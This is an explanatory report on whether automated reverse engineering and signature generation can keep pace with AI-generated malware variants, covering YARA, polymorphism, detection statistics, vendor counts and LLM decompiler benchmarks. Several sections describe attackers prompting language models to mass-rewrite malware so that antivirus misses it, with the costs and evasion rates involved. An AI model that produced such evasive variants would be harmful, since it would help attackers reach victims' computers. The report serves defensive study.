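# Can automated reverse engineering and signature generation keep pace with AI-generated malware variants?

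## What are malware variants and signatures, and what would keeping pace mean?

Malware is software written to steal from, spy on, extort or otherwise harm the people whose computers it runs on. Antivirus companies have long fought it by collecting malicious files, working out what the files have in common, and searching their customers' machines for the same features. A signature is one of these features, written as a pattern that a scanner can look for. The method fails when someone changes a malicious file enough to remove the pattern but the program still does the same harm. Analysts call such a changed copy a variant. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share an origin or much of their code.

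Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and code, make it easier for attackers to rewrite a program. They also make defenders' work easier, from reading an unfamiliar program to writing a new signature. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers is largely a matter of measurement, and this section defines the terms used in those measurements.

### From source code to binary

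Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the processor can carry out. Suppose the source contains the line `total = price * quantity`, with a comment above it about sales tax. The binary will contain instructions to fetch a number from one place, multiply it by a number from another, and store the result. The compiler drops the comment, and usually the names "price" and "quantity" too, because the processor doesn't need them. If the developer also removes the function names, the result is called a stripped binary. Compilers also rearrange code to make it run faster, for instance by copying a small function into every place that calls it, which makes it harder to see how the author divided the program. Different compilers, or the same compiler on different settings, will generally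 produce different bytes from the same source.

Malware mostly reaches analysts as binaries. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that attackers deliberately ship it as obfuscated binaries, which have been made harder to analyse without changing what they do. Working out what a binary does without its source code is called reverse engineering. Analysts often use a decompiler, which turns a binary back into something resembling source code, but with placeholders instead of the original names.

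An analyst can examine a suspicious file in two ways. Static analysis means reading the file's text strings, its instructions, and the list of operating-system functions it calls, without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the file on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, and recording which processes it starts, which files it creates or deletes, and which system settings it changes. Static analysis is quick and safe. But *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) says that malware authors can alter what static analysis examines without changing the program's behaviour, and that they have much more trouble changing the behaviour while still doing the harm they intend. Dynamic analysis takes longer, needs an elaborate set-up, and records only what the program does during that one run.

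### A toy signature

Many analysts write signatures in YARA, a text format for rules that combine strings or byte patterns with a logical condition. The rule below is a harmless example with invented strings.

```
rule Toy_Marmalade
{
    strings:
        $motto    = "seven teapots at dawn"
        $settings = "marmalade.cfg"
        $bytes    = { 4B 1F ?? 90 [2-4] C7 }

    condition:
        $bytes and ($motto or $settings)
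}
```

The first two strings are ordinary text. The last is a series of raw bytes in hexadecimal notation. Each pair of characters stands for one byte, `??` stands for any single byte, and `[2-4]` stands for any stretch of two to four bytes. According to the YARA manual, each name in the condition acts as a variable that is true if the scanner found the string and false otherwise. A file that contains the byte pattern and "marmalade.cfg" but not the motto matches, because the condition becomes "true and (false or true)", which is true. A file with both pieces of text but without the byte pattern does not match.

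Checking every string of every rule separately would be too slow, so the scanner takes a short fragment of each string, perhaps the letters "marm", and builds all the fragments into one search structure, called an Aho-Corasick automaton. It reads the file through this structure and notes each place where a fragment turns up. It compares the full string only at those places, then uses the results to evaluate each rule's conditions. A vaguely written rule can therefore be slow as well as inaccurate. Gen Digital, a security company, warns that very common fragments slow the scan because nearly every byte becomes a candidate for closer inspection.

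### How much change a detection survives

The narrowest kind of detection uses a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single byte produces an entirely different fingerprint. A blocklist of hashes almost never flags the wrong file, but it detects only exact copies of the files it lists.

Looser fingerprints can link files that are similar but not identical. A fuzzy hash gives similar values for similar files, so software can compare two files by measuring the distance between their hashes. A structural hash summarises properties such as a program's sections and the functions it imports, so files with different bytes can have the same hash. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) used several of these looser fingerprints to study a year of data from VirusTotal, an online service that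 scans submitted files with up to 70 antivirus engines.

A byte pattern like the one in the toy rule still matches a variant if the changes leave those bytes intact or stay within what the wildcards allow. Its usefulness therefore depends on which bytes the rule's writer chose. A long, distinctive sequence rarely occurs in harmless software but may be missing from the next variant, while a short one keeps working for longer but may also match unrelated programs.

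Behavioural rules describe actions in a sandbox report, so they can still detect malware that has been completely rewritten, as long as it performs the same actions. But harmless programs perform many of those actions too. In one case from Saul and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 model classified a harmless file as malware partly because the file changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had the model write a rule for that behaviour, and the rule flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless files (2.3%).

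### An old contest

Malware varied automatically long before language models existed. The earliest file-infecting viruses copied themselves exactly, and *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the first antivirus programs as glorified string searchers. Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. According to Securelist, a malware research website, the first virus to protect itself this way was Cascade, a DOS virus from the late 1980s. Each copy of Cascade looked different except for one unchanged piece of code, which was enough for scanners to find it.

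The first polymorphic virus, Chameleon, followed two years later. Polymorphic viruses remove the constant piece by generating a new decryption routine for every infection. According to Nachenberg, some of the engines that did this could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines. Packers, which work on a related principle, compress or encrypt a finished program and attach a small routine that restores it in memory at run time. One piece of malware can therefore take any number of outward forms without its author changing the source code.

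Defenders at first wrote a separate detection program by hand for each difficult polymorphic virus, which took days or months. Their lasting solution was what Nachenberg calls generic decryption, which relies on the fact that the virus must decrypt itself to run. The scanner runs the suspect file in a simulated computer, lets the virus decrypt its body, and searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. One signature could detect a virus's enormous number of encrypted forms because they all decrypted to the same body. Updates then took minutes or hours.

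The method required a limit on how long the scanner simulated each file. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would have caught almost every polymorphic virus of the day, but that would have been too slow for the average user.

In *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995) judged that antivirus work based on analysis by human experts was "just barely able to keep pace" with a little over three new viruses a day. Their team at IBM had a prototype "immune system" that analysed new viruses automatically and used the results to find and remove every copy on a machine.

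### How many malicious files there are

The figures are now far larger, and writers often repeat them without saying what was counted. Spence and colleagues, among others, cite the VirusTotal study for a figure of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. In the study, 732,000 is the daily average number of distinct files that at least one antivirus engine flagged between December 2020 and November 2021. Only about 515,000 of those were new to VirusTotal, and a flag from a single engine can be a mistake.

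Microsoft (2025) reported 4.5 million "net new malware file blocks" a day for the year to June 2025. The wording doesn't make clear whether a file blocked on two computers counts once or twice. Microsoft (2026) reported about 4.7 million a day for the following year. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives a much lower count, an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% from 2024. None of these totals separates out files that an AI model helped to write.

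No company sees all malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's feed with records from tens of millions of computers protected by one large security vendor. Fewer than 2% of the flagged files in the feed also appeared in the vendor's records. The vendor had detected 11.9 million malicious files that were absent from the feed, and in a random sample of one million of these, 89% had never reached VirusTotal.

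The number of files is also a poor guide to the number of different threats. Three Windows families (Berbew, Dinwod and Virlock) accounted for 36.7 million of the 235.7 million files in the VirusTotal data, almost 16%. Yet eight of the ten largest Windows families in the feed were each found on fewer than 2,000 of the vendor's customers' devices. They produced so many files because they mutate as they spread. Across all file types, the researchers estimated that about 33,800 families, including old ones, appeared during the year, or fewer than a hundred a day. That is perhaps thirty times the three new viruses a day of 1995, while the number of new files is some 170,000 times larger. The comparison is rough, but most of the growth is clearly in copies and variants, and a good signature can cover many of them at once.

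### Why false alarms set the limit

A detector that flagged every file would catch every variant, but it would also flag every harmless file. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

A detector's recall is the share of malicious files it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Precision matters most to the people who have to deal with the alarms.

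A detector with 95% recall that scans a million files, 1% of them malicious, catches 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious files. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless files, so more than half of its alarms are false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 990 false alarms and raises precision from 49% to 91%, while recall stays at 95%.

Malware may make up an even smaller share of files on real computers. The vendor in the VirusTotal study saw 686.5 million distinct files in a month, and its engine flagged 1.9 million of them, about 0.3%. The table shows how the same detector performs at both shares.

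| Malicious share of files | False positive rate | True alarms per million files | False alarms per million files | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 2,850 | 9,970 | 22% |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 2,850 | 997 | 74% |

The same effect makes many published test results look better than they would in use, because researchers often test on collections in which about half the files are malicious. When Saul and colleagues used Gemini 3 to classify sandbox reports for 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, it caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. About 92% of its alarms in that test were correct. If only 1% of files were malware, the same error rates would produce about 87,000 false alarms per million files, and only one alarm in ten would be correct. The researchers concluded that relying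 on the model's verdict alone was not practical.

### Three measures of keeping pace

Coverage is the number of variants that one detection recognises while its false positive rate stays tolerable. It determines how much work new variants create for defenders. If attackers release V new variants a day and each new detection covers c of them, defenders need roughly V/c new detections a day. At 515,000 new files a day, defenders would need 515,000 detections if they used only hashes, but about 515 if they used patterns that each covered a thousand variants. Variants that existing patterns already match require no new detections.

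VirusTotal's data suggest that a large share fell into this last group in 2021. Antivirus engines flagged between 41% and 47% of all new files on the first scan, depending on how many engines had to agree. Using the engines' first verdicts, van Liebergen and colleagues could assign 62% of new files to a named family. Coverage also shrinks over time as new malware resembles old malware less. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy concept drift.

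Delay is the time from the first sighting of a variant until a working detection for it reaches users' machines. A signature that arrives after a week does little against a file that attackers replace every day. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files that no engine flagged at first but at least four flagged later. The median wait was seven days and the mean almost 24, while 12% of the files changed status within a day. VirusTotal records a new verdict only when somebody resubmits the file or requests a fresh scan, so the engines may have been able to detect it sooner. The figures also exclude malware that no engine ever caught. The start of the delay is uncertain too, because files seen both on users' computers and on VirusTotal had typically appeared on the computers 4.4 hours earlier.

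Cost per file covers the computing and human labour of examining one file. Defenders pay it for harmless files as well as malicious ones. Matching files against known patterns costs very little. Alvarez (2026), in *YARA-X just got faster*, timed YARA-X, the successor to the YARA scanner, on 500 random VirusTotal files (about 24 gigabytes) with a large public collection of rules. The scan took 26 seconds, down from 58 before a change to the search software. At that speed, one such installation could scan about 1.65 million files a day, slightly more than the 1.5 million that VirusTotal's feed carried daily at the end of 2021.

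A sandbox run costs far more than a scan of this kind, and an expert's afternoon costs even more. Defenders therefore tend to run the cheap checks first and keep the expensive ones for files that remain in doubt. For example, Saul and colleagues' detector applies its rules to every sandbox report and passes a file to the language model only when too few rules match to settle the question. The average cost per file then depends mainly on how many files get past the cheap checks. A few thousand new variants that match no old pattern can occupy the sandboxes and analysts for days, even though a million that do match one would add almost no cost.

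## How many malware variants does AI produce, and do they get through?

Because variants that match old patterns add so little work, the number that matters is how many working variants reach people's computers and evade existing detections, and nobody has measured it. Security companies have published partial counts, and researchers have had language models rewrite known malware in the lab and then scanned the results. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) observed a trend in late 2025 of AI making attackers more productive at malware development, but did not give a number of files.

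### A new implant every day

In *APT36*, a March 2026 report from the security company Bitdefender, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues describe a campaign against the Indian government and its embassies. They attribute it with medium confidence to APT36, also known as Transparent Tribe, an espionage group based in Pakistan. The attackers produced new variants daily in several programming languages, including some so rare that detection tools have few patterns for them. Metadata from AI code editors and emoji in the programs' text showed that the attackers had used a language model. The report describes fourteen tools, a few of them older or adapted from public projects, so most of the daily variants were presumably new versions of the same programs.

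Many of the programs were faulty. One was supposed to steal browser passwords, but its developers had left a placeholder where their server's address should have been, so it could never send anything back. Another had a command for checking whether an infected computer was still online. The command reset the time of last contact before reading it, so the computer always appeared to be online.

Schipor and colleagues call the strategy "Distributed Denial of Detection" because the group tries to exhaust defenders with volume instead of outwitting them. They consider it a technical regression and argue that it targets signature scanning, which modern security products have moved beyond. But the implants did get through. Most identified victims had several implants on the same machine, each with its own channel to the attackers, who used the implants to collect and send out sensitive files. The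 researchers don't say which security products the victims ran, so it is hard to tell whether volume or weak protection let the attackers in. The group also kept its older, reliable tools as a fallback and did the actual hacking by hand.

Other companies have described similar production, but on a smaller scale or in vaguer terms. Gen Digital's *Promptmorphism* (2026) reports that attackers use language models to rewrite the loader, the small program that starts an attack, into endless new-looking variants. It compares this with an older practice in which a server sent each target a slightly different file while the later stages of the attack stayed the same. McAfee studied a campaign built on "vibe-coded" malware, which is written largely by prompting a model. According to VPN Central's *‘Vibe-coded’ malware campaign uses fake tools, CDNs, and file hosts*, McAfee found 48 versions of the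 campaign's main malicious file, and similar cryptocurrency wallet details helped link them.

### Files with AI traces

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware repositories for files that matched YARA rules designed to detect AI involvement. It found 22,331 between February 2025 and February 2026, or just under 60 a day. Kaspersky's daily average for all malicious files in 2025 was more than 8,000 times that.

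AI's true share could be far larger than that comparison suggests, because the rules catch only files with visible traces of AI use: emoji, tutorial-style comments, or citation markers left over from a chatbot's web search. Compilers discard comments, so such rules work best on scripts, which attackers distribute as readable text. Even a compiled program that a model wrote entirely may contain nothing for the rules to match.

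The rules can also match files that no model wrote. Emoji in batch scripts (simple lists of Windows commands) accounted for 30% of the matches and emoji in other code for another 9%, but people also put emoji in code. A further 15% came from rules for programs that call a language model while they run, or that contain the access keys for doing so, and a person could have written those programs too. Arctic Wolf's analysts examined 92 files by hand, but they chose them for variety and novelty, so the review can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other 22,000.

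When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% had no detections from signature-based antivirus products. The company interprets this as a sign of active evasion or new construction. But some of the files may have been harmless or broken. Several tried to load Mimikatz, a well-known Windows hacking program, as if it were a Python library, and crashed before doing anything malicious. More than half of all new files on VirusTotal in 2021 also had no detections on their first scan, so a file without any is not unusual.

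Arctic Wolf connects the volume with DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. The company's monthly figures start at 155 in February 2025, jump to 1,441 in March and peak at 2,454 in August. The series begins after the model's release, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. The figures also stopped rising, with 2,003 in July 2025 and 2,049 in January 2026. If AI was multiplying the supply of malware during those months, these rules didn't detect the increase.

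### Twelve files on protected computers

Neither count measures how often AI-linked malware reaches a well-defended computer. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated this in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It collected 405 files with some connection to AI and searched for them in the records of the company's customers' computers. It found twelve, and the company's products had blocked all of them. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations had submitted to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

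Not all of the twelve are AI-written malware. Eight were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was written with help from a language model. (Unit 42's text mentions seven variants, but its list has eight, and only eight brings the total to twelve.) FunkSec's author compiled seven of them in six days in January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 attributes to AI assistance. The most widespread file, however, was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 included another file because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait. AI branding can also produce much larger totals. Security MEA's *Kaspersky Detects 92,000+ Malware Attacks Disguised as AI Services* (2026) relays a count of more than 15,000 malware samples posing as AI agents in the first months of 2026. That count reflects what victims want to download and doesn't measure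 how attackers write code.

The 3% arrival rate offers little reassurance, because van Liebergen and colleagues found an overlap of under 2% for malware in general. Most files in public collections never show up at any one company's customers, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Unit 42 also searched by cryptographic hash, so it would have missed any freshly generated version of the 405 programs that an attacker sent to a target.

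The perfect blocking record has a similar weakness. All 405 files came from Unit 42's own analysis system, VirusTotal or published research, so somebody had already noticed them. A variant that got past the company's products and went unreported could not have entered the sample. The records of customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old when the study appeared. The title of SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* is therefore too strong. The study did not measure how often AI-assisted attacks succeed or how often comparable attacks without AI do.

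### Why the counts fit together

| Source | What it counted | Period | Result | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schipor and colleagues | One group's tools and known victims | Late 2025 to early 2026 | New variants daily, with several implants on most victims' machines | Other groups, and victims nobody identified |
| Arctic Wolf | Repository files matching AI-focused rules | February 2025 to February 2026 | 22,331 files | AI-written files without traces, and whether a file reached anyone |
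| Unit 42 | Known AI-linked files on customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405, all blocked | Files with other hashes, and other companies' customers |

The three results are compatible. Beginners can fill repositories with scripts that never run on a victim's machine, while a determined group infects a few dozen chosen targets with programs not much better than those scripts. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of its files to known attackers. The dates are also compatible, since the APT36 operators' messages began in December 2025, almost six months after Unit 42's records end.

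All three companies sell the kind of protection their reports recommend, so they benefit if customers believe that the threat is growing and that good products stop it. Arctic Wolf tested some of its samples against its own software and reported that the software blocked "the majority" before they could run, but gave no percentage. Unit 42's conclusion that most AI malware is research code is more credible because it makes the threat less alarming, which might not help sales. Its claim that existing products need no new methods deserves more caution because it rests on the company's own detections.

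A count of files also misses attacks that need few new ones. Two days after the 405-file study, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported a much darker assessment from the same team. It concerned AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and choosing their next step from the results. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described campaigns in which such agents broke into systems using standard tools. Attackers still use custom malware, though. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) reported on an AI-powered operation that used it against government servers.

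### Rewritten samples in the laboratory

Experiments can measure how much rewriting helps an attacker, because researchers can scan the same program before and after it is rewritten. Counts of malware found in the field don't allow that comparison. Early experiments date from the GPT-3 era. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 100 variants for each of several types of malware. Only 211 compiled into working programs, and they were partly effective at evading six antivirus products. In December 2024, Unit 42 showed that rewriting malicious JavaScript with a language model could make it evade detection more often.

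For *LLMalMorph* (2025), Akil, Li and colleagues used an open model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples. They submitted the variants to VirusTotal and measured the detection rate, the share of antivirus engines that flagged a file. Of the variants, 449 (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original. The average reduction was 31% for one simple sample but only 10–15% for three more complex ones. If 50 of 70 engines had flagged an original, a 10–15% reduction would leave roughly 40 to 45 flagging the variant.

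A machine-learning classifier did much worse, missing up to 91% of the variants of one sample, though that was the attacker's best result and came from one detector. In the four samples that the researchers checked, at least 66% of the evasive variants still behaved like the original, so up to about a third may have been useless. The process also wasn't fully automatic, because a malware expert had to fix code that wouldn't compile. According to the researchers, the scanning services relied mainly on signatures and static analysis, so the results are little evidence of how well products that watch a program run would do.

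AI models often break malicious code when they rewrite it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) examined cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers. Only 15% of the model's rewrites behaved as intended, and 22% did after further training. These snippets are far shorter than a Windows program, but a small error is enough to disable them. A study that counts every rewritten file as a variant without checking that it still works will overstate the threat.

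In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, write 200 versions of a small data-theft program, and kept only those that passed automated tests. For half of them, they also told the model to make each version different from the ones before. A working version cost $0.41 on average without that instruction and $0.73 with it, so anyone with access to such a model can afford thousands.

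The versions looked very different from one another. Clustering software sorts similar files into groups so that analysts can deal with many at once. For three of the program's four parts, it left about nine in ten of the deliberately varied versions ungrouped. Yet for two of the parts, one plain text signature matched all 100 versions in each set, and the other two parts never needed more than three signatures. A single rule could therefore catch about $73 worth of deliberately varied programs.

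That result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the signatures after seeing all 100 versions, whereas a defender may have only the first one or two. They tried to prevent false alarms by ruling out patterns made entirely of common programming vocabulary, which is a weaker check than scanning a large collection of harmless files. The experiment's instructions also fixed much of the text that the versions shared, so real attackers' programs may share less.

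### How much retraining recovers

Defenders can also generate rewritten samples and train their classifiers on them. *Phantomware* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that few researchers have tested this. Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*. Their classifiers identify an Android app's malware family from a map of which functions call which others. One classifier was right about 95% of the time on ordinary test data, but 34% of the time on 100 test samples that a language model had rewritten.

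The researchers then used a different model to create altered training examples and retrained the classifier with them added. The best version reached 44% accuracy on the same 100 samples, recovering about a sixth of the lost accuracy. A classifier trained with points randomly deleted from the maps, a crude method that uses no language model, reached 39%. With only 100 samples, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

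Retraining helped more when the rewritten files came from malware already in the training set, raising accuracy from 48% to as much as 72%. This case is closer to that of a defender who has caught one version of a program and expects more. Even at 72%, the classifier misclassified more than a quarter of the files. The researchers did not run the rewritten malware, so some of the samples that fooled the classifier might not have worked.

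The same classifier also did poorly on real malware that nobody had rewritten for the test. Its accuracy was 57.7% on a second collection of Android apps, which differed from its training data, and the best retraining raised that to 64.4%. The ordinary variety of malware, which defenders faced before attackers had language models, therefore produced a drop more than half as large as the one from 95% to 34%.

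## How well can machine learning turn binaries back into source code?

When a new variant gets past existing detections, an analyst has to work out what it does before writing a detection for it, usually starting with a decompiler. Classical decompilers follow hand-written rules and produce code that is mostly faithful but slow to read. Code from language models is much easier to read, but it doesn't always do what the original program does.

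### How a classical decompiler works

Researchers most often test Hex-Rays, the commercial decompiler in the IDA Pro analysis package, and Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that decompilers share. A loader reads the file's format and finds the code and data. A disassembler then translates the bytes into assembly, a text version of the processor's instructions, and works out where each function begins and ends. This step already involves some guesswork, because a program may calculate the address of its next instruction only while it runs.

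The decompiler converts the assembly into an intermediate representation, a simpler language that is the same for every type of processor and shows what each instruction does to memory. It divides this code into blocks and maps the jumps between them. A jump back to an earlier block suggests a loop, and a block with two exits suggests an "if". The decompiler infers the program's variables and their types by following values from one instruction to the next. Finally, it outputs code close to C, with "goto" statements for jumps that don't fit a tidier structure.

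Compiling a program permanently removes some information. The binary loses comments, names and macros (shorthand that programmers define for repeated code), and a named field in a data structure becomes a position in memory. A decompiler may show `customer->balance` as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`.

Decompilers infer details such as variable types, and sometimes get them wrong. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Hex-Rays. In one, the decompiler treated a signed byte as unsigned, so a later check for a negative value could never succeed and a working part of the program became unreachable. In another, it split a 28-byte block of memory into a 24-byte array and a separate number, and the recovered program read that number as 0 instead of 16,893.

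### Translating assembly or repairing a decompiler's output

Researchers have applied language models to the task in two main ways. End-to-end models translate assembly directly into C. Refinement models rewrite the output of a classical decompiler, so they start with its analysis and also with its mistakes. (Agents can also call a decompiler as one tool among several.)

*Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that used a general-purpose model to refine the decompiled code of 100 programming-contest programs and got 42 to compile. LLM4Decompile, released in 2024, is a family of open models trained specifically for decompilation. Some refine a decompiler's output, and others work directly from the binary. Later projects have often built on LLM4Decompile or used it for comparison.

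Training a model to recover source code requires many compiled functions paired with their source. To build *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,961 GitHub projects at four levels of optimisation (rearranging code for speed) and kept the debugging records that link instructions to source lines. Optimisation scrambles these records, so they paired each compiled function with the source function that shared the most lines with it. They then discarded 98% of the 100 million functions collected, mostly library code and duplicates.

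The filtering made a large difference. A small version of LLM4Decompile initially passed 16.2% of the tests on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. Further training on the filtered pairs raised this to 20.9%, while training on the same number of unfiltered pairs lowered it to 15.9%.

*SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits refinement into two tasks. One model rewrites the program's structure with placeholders for most names, and another replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. On HumanEval, this raised the share of functions that passed their tests from 54.9% to 63.8%. The share rose to 69.0% after further training that rewarded the structure model for code that compiled and the naming model for names close in meaning to the originals.

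Neither reward depended on what the code did when it ran. The researchers considered using tests to check this, but judged that writing them for real programs and recreating the conditions those programs need would often take too much work.

### One function in three versions

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, show what can go wrong with a small function called decode6. It converts a position number into x and y coordinates on a grid. The grid consists of vertical bands six columns wide, except that the last band may have a different width. This is the core of the source code, slightly simplified:

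```
band = v / (6 * height);
last = (width - 4) / 6;
size = 6;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    size = width - 6 * last;
}
rest = v - 6 * height * band;
*x = 6 * band + rest % size;
*y = height - 1 - rest / size;
```

A classical decompiler recovers the same arithmetic. With the placeholder names that it would use for a stripped binary, its output looks roughly like this:

```
v6 = a1 / (6 * a3);
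v7 = (a2 - 4) / 6;
v8 = 6;
if ( v6 >= v7 ) {
    v8 = a2 - 6 * v7;
    v6 = v7;
}
*a4 = (a1 - 6 * a3 * v6) % v8 + 6 * v6;
*a5 = a3 - 1 - (a1 - 6 * a3 * v6) / v8;
```

SK2Decompile rewrote the function as follows (the variable names here match the source code's, to make comparison easier):

```
size = 6;
band = v / (height * size);
last = (width - 4) / size;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    size = width - last * size;
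}
*x = (v - band * height * size) % size + band * size;
*y = height - 1 - (v - band * height * size) / size;
```

The rewrite looks neat, but it uses one variable, `size`, for both the standard band width of six columns and the width of the current band. On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, both versions correctly place position 100 in the last band, band 2, which is 4 columns wide. The source code subtracts the 96 positions in the two earlier bands, leaving 4, and gets x = 12 and y = 6. The rewrite treats the earlier bands as if they were also 4 columns wide, so it subtracts only 64, leaving 36, and gets x = 8 and y = −2, which is off the grid.

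LLM4Decompile made a different mistake, replacing a division with a multiplication whose result doesn't fit in 64 bits for very large grids. Both rewrites still passed all ten tests supplied with the function, because none reached the last band or used large numbers. When Liu, Raff and Micinski generated 100 new inputs, SK2Decompile's version was right on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66. The output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right on all 100.

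### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers judge decompiled code in three ways. Readability is how easily a person can understand the code, which researchers usually estimate with a formula or another language model. Recompilability is whether a compiler accepts it. Re-executability is whether the recompiled code passes the original program's tests, so the result depends on how thorough those tests are.

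The most readable decompiled code is often not the most correct. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Decompile-Bench, tested decompilers on 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. It put each decompiled function back into its program, ran the program on stored inputs, and checked whether it took the same branches as before. Hex-Rays did best, with 41.8% of its functions passing. A specialised model called MLM scored far higher than Hex-Rays for readability, 1,581 against 1,162 on a chess-style rating scale, but only 20.0% of its functions passed.

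Optimisation also makes decompilation harder. Hex-Rays scored 52.3% on unoptimised code and 36.1% at the highest optimisation setting. In tests by Tan, Li and colleagues, SK2Decompile's score on HumanEval fell from 86.6% to 57.5%.

Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, in *Does Representation Matter?*, tested five commercial models in June 2025 on 306 functions compiled without optimisation. They gave the models either assembly or one of three intermediate representations, and asked for ten attempts each time. The best result was 74.8% fully correct, from assembly. (The text credits GPT-4.1, but the chart's percentages add up only if the figure belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.)

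A more abstract representation raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's share of fully correct attempts from 13.7% to 32.8%, but it also raised the share that failed to compile from 10.6% to 28.4%. Even the larger GPT-4.1 struggled with complex functions. Its success rate fell from about 86% on the simplest tenth to 11% on the most complex, by a measure of the effort needed to understand the code. These models are well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

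| Test | Material | Best classical decompiler | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, Tian and colleagues | HumanEval exercises | 18.2% (IDA) | 20.9% (retrained LLM4Decompile) |
| Tan, Li and colleagues | HumanEval exercises | Not tested | 69.0% (SK2Decompile) |
| Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues | 306 unoptimised functions | Not tested | 74.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Gao and colleagues | 23,400 functions from real programs | 41.8% (Hex-Rays) | 34.6% (GPT-4o) |
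| Liu, Raff and Micinski | 291 functions from GitHub libraries | 78% (Hex-Rays) | 71% (GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays) |

The percentages measure how often the recovered code behaved correctly, but they aren't comparable between rows. Ghidra passed about 14% of the HumanEval exercises in tests by Tan, Tian and colleagues and 81% in tests by Liu, Raff and Micinski. Much of the gap probably comes from what the testers add to the code before compiling it. Cui and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the functions Hex-Rays recovered from one collection of Linux utilities compiled on their own. That rose to 69% after the missing type definitions and declarations were added.

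Comparisons within a row are safer. In both tests on real programs, Hex-Rays beat every model. SK2Decompile, which led on the exercises, matched the original on only 32% of the GitHub functions.

Whole programs are much harder to recover than single functions. Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote 240 test functions, grouped them into eight source files, and compiled the files in different ways to produce 640 binaries. A language model had up to 50 attempts to get each decompiled program to compile. With the best combination of decompiler and model, only 1.2% of the programs printed exactly the same output as the original, and about another 21% matched in part. Each file had around 30 functions, so a mistake in one could keep a program's output from matching exactly. The choice of decompiler changed the results about twentyfold, compared with 1.6-fold for the choice of repair model. The researchers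 therefore recommend improving decompilers before using bigger models.

### Fluent code that does something else

In their main experiment, Liu, Raff and Micinski used a fuzzer, which keeps altering inputs to reach new parts of a program. They ran each original function and its decompiled version on the same inputs, then compared the return values and changes to memory. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of the GitHub functions and matched the original for 74%. After LLM4Decompile rewrote that output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. The model broke more functions than it fixed, yet it would have scored higher than Ghidra on a benchmark that checked only whether the code compiled.

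Ghidra marks what it can't resolve with placeholders, which often stop the code from compiling. A refinement model tends to replace them with plausible field names, types and function calls, some of which exist in neither the binary nor the source code. Among rewrites of the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such additions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Harder functions may lead to more additions and more errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that the additions caused the failures. But a more conservative system, which edits Ghidra's output in place, stayed close to Ghidra both in how often its code compiled (74%) and in how often it matched the original (69%).

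The researchers also tested 287 functions with publicly known security flaws. In 25 cases, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw. Someone looking for the flaw in the rewritten code could conclude that it wasn't there.

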